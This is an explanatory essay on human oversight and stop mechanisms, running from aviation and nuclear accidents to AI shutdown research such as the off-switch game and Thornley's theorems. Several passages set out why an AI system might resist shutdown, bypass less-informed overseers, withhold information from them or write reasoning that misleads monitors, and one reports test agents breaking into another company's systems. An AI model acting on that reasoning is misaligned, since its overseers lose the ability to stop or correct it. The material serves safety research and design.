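Pilots landing an airliner face a decision much like whether to press a stop button. Airlines set limits on speed, rate of descent and alignment with the runway that an aircraft must meet by a certain height. If it doesn't, the approach is "unstable" and the pilots should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. They have the instruments, training, authority and controls to do it.

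Pilots almost never break off an unstable landing approach and go around. About 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and only about 3 per cent of those end in a go-around, while the rest end in a landing, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, used surveys of pilots and managers to find out why pilots continue unstable approaches instead of going around. Pilots thought the limits for a stable approach were unrealistic for everyday flying and underestimated the risk of breaking them. Managers were generally not involved in enforcing the go-around policy. Pilots who continued an unstable approach usually landed safely, and the industry had come to accept the practice.

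Blajev and Curtis call this disregard of the policy arguably the greatest threat to flight safety. They estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents, but their calculation is doubtful. An earlier study found that a go-around could have prevented 83 per cent of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. Blajev and Curtis multiplied this by the 65 per cent of accidents that happen during approach and landing, as if all of those were runway excursions. Also, just over half of the landing excursions in the earlier study followed a stable approach, so full compliance with the policy would not have prevented them.

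Going around can also be dangerous. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Pilots should go around only when continuing is riskier, and for a slightly unstable approach it may not be. Pilots were therefore not necessarily wrong to continue the other 97 per cent of the time, but the 3 per cent figure still shows that a written duty to stop can have almost no effect on what people do.

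The report recommended rewriting the limits so that pilots would take them seriously, setting targets for compliance, and following up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Blajev and Curtis thought automatic alerts might help most, because they rely less on the judgement of a pilot who is already intent on landing.

### Three Mile Island

Operators can also intervene when they should leave the machine alone. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, but its fuel kept producing heat and had to stay covered with water.

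A relief valve had opened to let out pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water was escaping. A light in the control room had gone out, which meant only that the valve was no longer receiving the power that held it open, but the operators thought this meant the valve had closed.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and poured in around 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, which was rising. They had been trained not to let the tank fill up, because the pressure would then be hard to control. So they switched off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

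The water level in the pressuriser was misleading because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the pressuriser, which filled while the reactor emptied. The US nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument showed how much water covered the fuel. Part of the fuel melted. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience.

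There was evidence of the leak in the control room. Pressure was falling while the water level rose, which nobody on the shift had seen before. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to readings close to 200. About a hundred alarms also went off within minutes. One operator later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave him no useful information.

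The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a backup valve behind it. One of them testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested this, and another time that the crew had run out of other ideas. If the supervisor did suggest it, he quickly found the right explanation without having spent two hours working from the wrong one.

A valve in the machine stuck, one of its lights misled the operators, and they had been trained for a different emergency, so the accident does not show that they should have trusted the machine. The NRC blames a combination of equipment failures, design problems and human error. The accident had no detectable effects on anyone's health, and it led to better training and instruments throughout the American nuclear industry.

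### The 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had to fight automation that was wrong. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that in both cases a single faulty sensor caused MCAS to force the aircraft into repeated dives.

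The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had asked the US aviation regulator for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual, and the regulator agreed, according to a passage from the congressional investigation quoted by AirInsight, an aviation news site. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* adds that the chief engineer of the 737 MAX project had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Wiener had warned that the designer and the operator of a machine might both lack an effective understanding of it. In this case, they lacked it because of how Boeing handled information about MCAS, which was fairly simple software that did not learn and that some Boeing engineers understood well.

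The pilots could stop it with two cockpit switches that cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the switches and landed safely. The crew that crashed pulled the nose back up more than 20 times but never used the switches.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a familiar fault in the tail's motor and respond within about four seconds. During development, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Pilots on real flights also had to deal with several other warnings that the same faulty sensor had set off.

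By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and reminded them of the switches. The Ethiopian crew knew what was wrong and followed the procedure by using the switches, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the tail back with the hand wheel. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### When a machine overrules the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, or because a hard turn has drained blood from their brain and made them pass out. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, so since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which takes control from the pilot.

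The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then hands back control. It has saved more than ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the ground faster than sound. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness.

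MCAS also moved an aircraft without the pilot's approval, but it acted on one sensor's reading in situations where the pilots had good reason to disagree. The F-16 system acts only when it is almost too late to pull up. Hardly any pilot would want to continue the dive at that point, so the system rarely interferes with what they meant to do. Its pilots also know it is there and can override it.

This is close to what Bainbridge recommended for failures that develop within seconds. Like a limit on a trading firm's positions, it works only if engineers can define the danger exactly. An AI system that decides who gets a loan has no equivalent of the terrain map.

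### Oversight on paper

Many laws and policies nevertheless rely on a person to correct an AI system's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 of them. Some forbid governments from leaving certain decisions entirely to a machine. Others require that an official be able to override the machine, or that the official's part in the decision be "meaningful".

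Green concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies may make matters worse, because they let a government adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that someone is checking it. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal.

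His evidence mostly concerns officials who check one prediction at a time, often under time pressure. It doesn't prove that every kind of oversight fails, and in the bird experiment people improved on the machine's decisions. But it is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the agency, because nobody can know whether the safeguard works without measuring how often reviewers catch errors.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how such reviewers can be blamed after an accident for a system over which they had little control. She called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because taking the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Three Mile Island was one of her examples.

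The same pattern appeared in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for automated driving and reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

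Vasquez had been looking down at a phone for much of the journey, and she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, for hours at a time, and research since Mackworth had shown how badly people do this. A court can reasonably hold her responsible, but convicting her doesn't make other safety drivers more attentive.

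### Conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that, to oversee a machine well, a person needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, and intentions that fit the role. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise these conditions in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, their report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

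The condition about intentions helps to explain why people sometimes fail to intervene even when they meet the other conditions. The riders who walked past the trapped man at Davis station could see the stop button, and pilots who continue unstable approaches know how to go around. A reviewer whose employer pays her for each case she approves may have the power and knowledge to reject a case but little desire to do so.

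Sterz and colleagues also argue that an overseer is effective exactly when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If this is right, someone who lacks the necessary power or knowledge is not responsible for what happens, so blaming them, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, is unfair as well as useless for safety. This is a philosophical argument about what responsibility requires, and courts do not always follow it.

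Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of the same seminar, break the conditions down into questions that an organisation can answer. Do the overseers have the right information, can they notice it, and do they interpret it correctly? Can they act, and is there an action that would work? At Three Mile Island the most important information was missing, the alarms hid much of the rest, and the operators' training led them to misinterpret what they saw. The Ethiopian pilots interpreted the situation correctly but had no action that worked.

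Gaube and colleagues tried their questions on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they noticed that two people shared oversight and each might leave it to the other, which is useful to know before something goes wrong. But nobody has yet tested whether answering the questions helps overseers catch more errors. The researchers also accept that it may be impossible to oversee a system of many interacting AI agents in real time.

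### Measures that researchers have tested

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its advice or show how confident it is. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, neither made a significant difference on average. An explanation can help people find a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. It looked more promising to divide the work in advance, so that the person and the AI each do the parts they are better at, but only three experiments tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance.

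There is better evidence for Bainbridge's suggestion that operators sometimes do the task by hand. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy had volunteers take over an automated task for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards these volunteers caught more of the automation's failures than those who had only watched. A company could copy this cheaply where doing the task by hand is safe, but not where the machine is much faster or better than the staff.

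Letting people see the machine fail during training also helps. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, volunteers used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned about possible errors, though some of the first group still followed a wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge advised against deliberately making a working system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, so trainers should use a simulator for such failures.

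Software can also make people think before they see the machine's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of doing this, such as having people make their own decision first or wait before the AI's suggestion appeared. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the suggestions simply came with explanations, although they still accepted some. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced their over-reliance most, so an employer who buys the version staff prefer may get the one that makes them least careful.

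## Would a machine let a less informed person stop it?

An escalator makes no plans, so it doesn't work against the person who presses its stop button. AI systems that plan how to reach a goal may be different, because they can take into account the people who might stop them. According to Perez, what is new about agentic AI is that a capable enough system might find a way to avoid being stopped.

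### Why a goal can be a reason to keep running

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If somebody switches it off on the way, it can't deliver the coffee. A robot that takes whichever actions give it the best chance of delivering coffee will therefore choose to stay on, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, and it may disable its off switch if it can.

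Samuel's objection that machines have no will does not affect this argument, because "wants" and "knows" can be shorthand for how a system behaves. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, points out that the game-playing program MuZero acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent. But this goal makes no difference to whether MuZero stops, because resisting would require both information about its off switch and a way to interfere with it, and MuZero has neither.

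The coffee robot has a single goal, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people ask of it, and that refusing an order to shut down would frustrate that goal. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried in 2023 to show that resistance is likely anyway. They assumed that training settles a system's goals only for the situations it has met, and that all goals consistent with its training are equally likely. In a new situation where shutting down is one option among many, few of those goals make it the best choice. Thorstad rejects this account of training because systems apply what they learn to new cases. One that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related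 objection to an earlier theorem, arguing that knowing what most possible goals would favour tells you little about how a particular system will behave.

Researchers have produced resistance to shutdown in artificial tests, but incident records contain few real cases. Most work on the problem is therefore theory about what a system would have reason to do.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot aims to do what is good for the person it works for, but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action and has three options: act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off; or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

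As an invented example, suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20.

- Acting yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action if it would do harm and allows it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is best whenever the person always chooses what is better for her and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is nearly certain that it is good.

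But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then

value of deferring = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. Deferring is worth 5 if the person is wrong a quarter of the time, but only 2 if she decides by tossing a coin, in which case the robot does better to bypass her. An overseer's ignorance therefore weakens the machine's reason to defer, even though the machine is trying to serve her.

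The error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile also depends on how confident the robot is. The next table uses the same gain and loss and varies only the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is best if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
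| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never better than acting |

Few human overseers do as well as the third row requires. The hypothetical reviewer who caught 9 errors in 10 but overrode 5 per cent of correct decisions would lower the value of deferring to about 9.4, so a robot that is 99 per cent confident would bypass her. Even a perfect judge adds only 0.2 at that level of confidence, and a long enough wait for an answer would outweigh that gain.

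The table uses the robot's confidence, which may be misplaced. A robot that is 99 per cent confident but right only half the time has the same reason to bypass people as one that is right 99 times in 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident system will be hard to correct.

They also studied people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, then

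reason to defer = variance of the estimate × responsiveness of the person − size of the average estimate × probability that she overrules the robot.

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value to her rises. If it is zero, the robot learns nothing about that value when she presses the switch, and has no reason to defer to her. The variance measures the robot's uncertainty, and it multiplies the value of her judgement.

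Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The difficulty is that in their off-switch game, the machine's own estimates determine whom it treats like the toddler.

A designer could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more often. But this makes the robot less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) summarizes the original paper's result that a robot that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what is good for the person only from her. If it had another source, the robot might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then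 decide.

### When the machine knows more

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the deletion code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for her:

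| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The average over all four cases is then 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75. Even though she makes no mistakes and the assistant aims only to benefit her, the best policy is to run the code without asking her in half the cases.

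Garber and colleagues prove that a machine loses nothing by always deferring to a person who knows everything it knows. They also prove that it loses nothing by never deferring when it knows everything the person knows. So in theory, a machine whose only goal is to help has no reason to let a strictly less informed person stop it.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In another version of the example, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the woman can see only the first digit, the assistant does best by always asking, which yields an average payoff of 1. When she can see the whole number, always asking yields 7/6, but running one of the two types of code without asking yields 4/3.

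One remedy is for the machine to report what it knows. In the first example, if the assistant told her which code it had, she could agree in the two good cases and refuse in the two bad ones. The average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always ask. This works in general if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which one more possible message changes the machine from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

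The reports must also be accurate. People who oversee AI models often rely on the models' written reasoning. In October 2026 Google reported that penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning had made that reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. An overseer who uses such reasoning to decide whether to halt a model may overestimate how well she understands what it is doing.

Machines may have a reason to keep people ignorant. In the file example, the assistant asks only about modern code, so the woman can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider people who overlook such clues. Giving these people more information can lead to worse results, so a machine that could choose what to show them might sometimes show them less.

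These results assume that asking has no downside, that there is only one decision and that the person is rational. Garber and colleagues do not know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. Bypassing people only when that is best for them is still a concern, they argue, because "best" here means maximising a score that may leave out things people care about. A person needs the switch most when the score is wrong, and the machine's calculation does not include that possibility.

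### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Training can also teach a machine to avoid interruptions. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. If the robot's training counts these interruptions as part of the task, carrying boxes earns only about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owner wanted it to fetch boxes. A robot might learn to disable its stop button in the same way.

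Their remedy is to train the robot as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some training methods, such as Q-learning, already do this. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the system will make the best available move next, whatever it actually does. A similar method called Sarsa uses the move the system actually makes, so a forced stop lowers the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a system trained by Q-learning eventually learns to behave as if nobody had interrupted it. The same is true of Sarsa if the designer replaces each forced move in the calculation with one the system would have chosen.

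The proof requires that the stop button sometimes have no effect early in training, because if a stop always works in some situation, the robot may never learn what would have happened there. The button's reliability can approach 100 per cent only over time. That is acceptable in a warehouse but not for a machine that could do serious harm while it learns.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every training method can be made safe in this way, and mention policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Designers often train language models with such methods. A robot that behaves as if nobody will interrupt it also won't prepare for a stop scheduled for two in the morning. The approach removes a bias that comes from training, but does not help with a system that can work out for itself that a stop would prevent it from reaching its goal.

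### The shutdown problem

Thornley requires designers to build a system that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why these requirements are hard to combine.

According to the first theorem, a system that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the press will try to cause it. This assumes, among other things, that the system looks at least one step ahead and does not object to tampering with the button for its own sake.

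A designer might therefore want a system that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. The second theorem shows that such a system is unlikely to be useful. Suppose a system searches for facts and can find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must then prefer a long run with 3 facts to a short run with 3. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run are ties. In at least 30 pairs, the system has a preference about how long it runs, and so may have a reason to interfere with the button.

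The third theorem concerns patience. A system that will accept a smaller gain now for a larger one later will, in some cases, also accept a smaller gain now to control the shutdown button later. The more patient the system is, the more it will give up for that control, but impatient systems are not very useful.

Thornley intends the theorems to guide designers in choosing which assumption to break. The second theorem assumes that the system either ranks any two outcomes or regards them as exactly equal. People often do neither. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm adds £100 to the salary. If she had regarded the two careers as exactly equal, the extra £100 would have made her prefer law. Thornley is exploring systems with gaps of this kind in their preferences.

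Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to have preferences only between games of the same length. The agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button to prolong the game. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, while choosing the length of the game more or less at random. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If most of the coins can be reached only in a longer game, an ordinary agent prolongs the game and the trained agent often doesn't. The loss has no upper limit, because the designers can always add more coins that can be reached only in a longer game.

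Thorstad also doubts that the first theorem applies to a system that someone has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a system that cares about people's preferences would treat a shutdown request as evidence that something is wrong. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness, since a system that rates the person's judgement poorly would give the request little weight. Another solution is to train systems to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley thinks nobody could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, because designers cannot yet predict or explain what their systems do. Thorstad replies that a system can be far from perfectly obedient and still heed an urgent warning that it is about to cause a catastrophe. The two disagree mainly about how far training can be trusted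 to carry over to emergencies.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

If a designer gives a system a penalty of 1,000 points for ignoring a stop command, the system will still ignore the command when finishing its task is worth 1,001. A larger penalty only raises how much the task must be worth before the system ignores the command. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose that obeying the command should outrank any amount of success at the task. The system would compare its options first by whether they obey the command and only then by how well they complete the task, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before considering the second. When nobody has told it to stop, it would pursue its task as usual.

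Designers may also make people look less reliable than they are. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Someone who cannot compare the two but has to choose may choose differently next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to the machine, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Letting people say they cannot choose would avoid this.

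*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies a ranking of this kind to the game in which each side has private information. Its system keeps the off switch available regardless of what either side knows, so giving the person more information no longer makes the machine defer less. But the paper treats accepting correction and doing good overall as logically independent, so a system may have either without the other.

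An absolute rule works only as well as its wording and the training behind it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) warns that a system would be motivated to find loopholes in its duties, such as passing its task to a copy of itself before shutting down as ordered. Designers also cannot write the rule directly into a trained model, as they could with an ordinary program, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. A system that always obeys will also obey when the order comes from an attacker, or from a toddler on a motorway.

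### A machine that tries to switch itself off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) deliberately breaks one of Thornley's requirements by suggesting that shutdown be the system's main goal and useful work its second. The designer puts the system inside two nested sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The inner sandbox is fairly weak, and the outer one is as strong as possible. A button outside the inner sandbox shuts the system down. The system works while it cannot reach the button, but if it becomes capable enough to escape the inner sandbox, it presses the button, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

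The system's own abilities trigger the halt, so this approach does not depend on a well-informed overseer. But the designer has to make sure every dangerous ability opens the inner sandbox. If the danger is that the system gains unrestricted access to the internet, the designer can set up a web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. If the danger is that the system learns to manipulate people, the designer could put the button behind puzzles about what people think. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating someone.

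Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous system this way if four assumptions held:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system at some level in between before they build a dangerous one.
3. That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. People then stop building more capable systems.

He calls these assumptions rather strong. The second fails if ability jumps suddenly from one model to the next. The third fails if training has also taught the system to finish every task, since it may then delay its shutdown to complete the work. A badly specified goal could be worse, because the system might destroy a great deal else to ensure its own shutdown. People might also come to depend on a system that one day reaches the button and shuts itself down.

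The fourth assumption may be the least realistic. A company whose expensive model keeps shutting itself down could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and each time it would be removing some of the protection itself.

Each of these methods requires designers to get at least part of the machine's goals or training right. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a response to the off-switch game, Ryan Carey argued that a shutdown button is a last resort for when designers have got much of the goals or training wrong. He wanted a small, simple module that detects stop commands and overrides the rest of the system, with code that engineers could check as rigorously as seL4's. The rest of the system must still have no incentive to remove the module, though this matters less if the stop mechanism is outside the model and beyond its reach.

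## What does it take to halt a complex system safely?

Using a stop mechanism can do harm even if the machine cannot tamper with it. Perez compares four kinds of system to show how stopping gets harder. An escalator has one button, and pressing it usually leaves riders safer. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because an abrupt stop could cause an explosion. Stopping one train on a railway endangers the trains behind it. An agentic AI system runs on services and equipment that belong to several firms, so much of it may keep running if only one firm halts its part.

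### Cutting the power or stopping under control

Even a single machine can stop in more than one way. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial equipment, summarises for its customers:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
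- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also uses the motors to bring the machine to rest, but leaves the power on.

A robot arm swinging a heavy part across a workshop can be stopped in three ways. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so they can't slow the arm, and it may coast off its path until friction or a mechanical brake stops it. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm before cutting their power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on and the arm holding the part in mid-air, ready to resume, but a second fault could set it moving again. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, accepts categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops but rules out category 2.

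A controlled stop is gentler than cutting the power, but it relies on the machine's controls, which may be the part that has failed. Cutting the power works even then. Engineers can combine the two by giving the controls a fixed time, say two seconds, to stop the machine, and then cutting the power whether or not it has stopped.

### Shutting down a chemical plant

Cutting the power to a chemical plant stops its pumps but not the reactions inside it. If a reactor loses its cooling while the mixture is giving off heat, the mixture gets hotter, reacts faster and may burst the vessel. Operators therefore stop adding ingredients first and keep cooling until the reaction dies down.

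Many plants can also do this automatically. In a safety instrumented system, sensors measure conditions such as temperature, and a controller compares them with preset thresholds. When a reading crosses its threshold, the system "trips" and moves valves to bring the plant to a safe state.

The threshold that triggers a shutdown has to allow for the time the shutdown takes. Suppose a reactor becomes dangerous at 200°C, and its temperature can rise by up to 2 degrees a second. If it keeps rising at that rate for 10 seconds after the shutdown is triggered, while the valve closes and the reaction slows, it will gain another 20 degrees, so engineers must set the threshold below 180°C. Setting it much lower would be safer but would cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

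Engineers usually design these systems so that a breakdown also leads to the safe state. For example, a spring pushes the supply valve shut and an electrical signal holds it open, so the valve closes if the plant loses power or someone cuts the cable. A valve for cooling water should open instead. According to Perez, this design is common industry practice, although the technical standard does not require it.

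Fail-safe design does not protect against every failure. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was supposed to close when it lost power, but it jammed open. Plants therefore have several layers of protection: operators who respond to alarms, automatic shutdown, relief valves, and walls or basins that contain a leak.

The first layer failed at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. Alarms showed high pressure, but staff blamed a familiar problem with water in a vent pipe. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

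Attackers can target the automatic shutdown system itself. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, that was designed to reprogram the safety controllers in a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered the attack because it accidentally put the controllers into their safe state, which shut the plant down. If the controllers had not been designed to enter that state, the attackers might have left the plant running with no automatic protection.

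### Stopping one train among many

A train that stops between stations blocks the line for the trains behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of such a train to walk back along the track for at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping small explosive charges to the rail. When the next train's wheels set off a charge, its driver had to stop and then go on cautiously. If he received no further signal, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Like the spring in the supply valve, this rule made stopping the default when communication failed.

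Railway crews can clip a wire across both rails. The signalling system then treats that stretch of line as occupied and turns the signals behind their train to danger.

Stopping a train at once may also be less safe for its passengers. When someone pulls the alarm on a modern British train, the brakes come on if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to stop or go on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. The alarm is then a request to the driver, and passengers need to know that someone has received it. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm but noticed little or no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

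A stopped train also has to stay stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which lose pressure unless a locomotive is running. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died.

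A safe state should last without anyone or anything maintaining it. The same applies to software. When a separate program is blocking an AI agent's payments, they should stay blocked even if that program crashes.

### Six places to halt an AI agent

An AI agent's model and the conventional program that carries out its instructions usually run on different firms' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt such a system:

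| Where the halt acts | Who usually controls it | What the halt leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's developer | The program may still carry out instructions it has already received |
| Connections to tools and services | The deployer | The program keeps running and may try another tool |
| The program's server | The deployer or a cloud company | The program can start again on another server, and the model still serves everyone else |
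| The model's servers | The model's developer | The program keeps running, and requests it has already sent to tools go ahead |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Few practical controls exist, because export rules cover who may buy chips and not how they run |
| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | Records of what happened may be lost, and effects elsewhere remain |

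Nobody controls all six. Even cutting a data centre off from the grid may not stop its computers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent cases in which data centres lost grid power and kept running on their own backup supply.

An agent can also be stopped at the systems it acts on. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before knowing where it came from. This protected Hugging Face, but such a defence doesn't protect an agent's other targets.

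### An agent that places orders

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to buy stock, and a fault makes it order ten times too much. When the supervisor notices, the supplier has received payment for order A. The supplier has confirmed order B, and the bank will pay for it tonight. The model has issued the instruction to place order C, but the program has not yet sent the order. The model is about to decide on order D. The table shows what happens if the supervisor has the developer halt the model, and what happens if she instead cuts the agent's connections to the ordering site and the bank.

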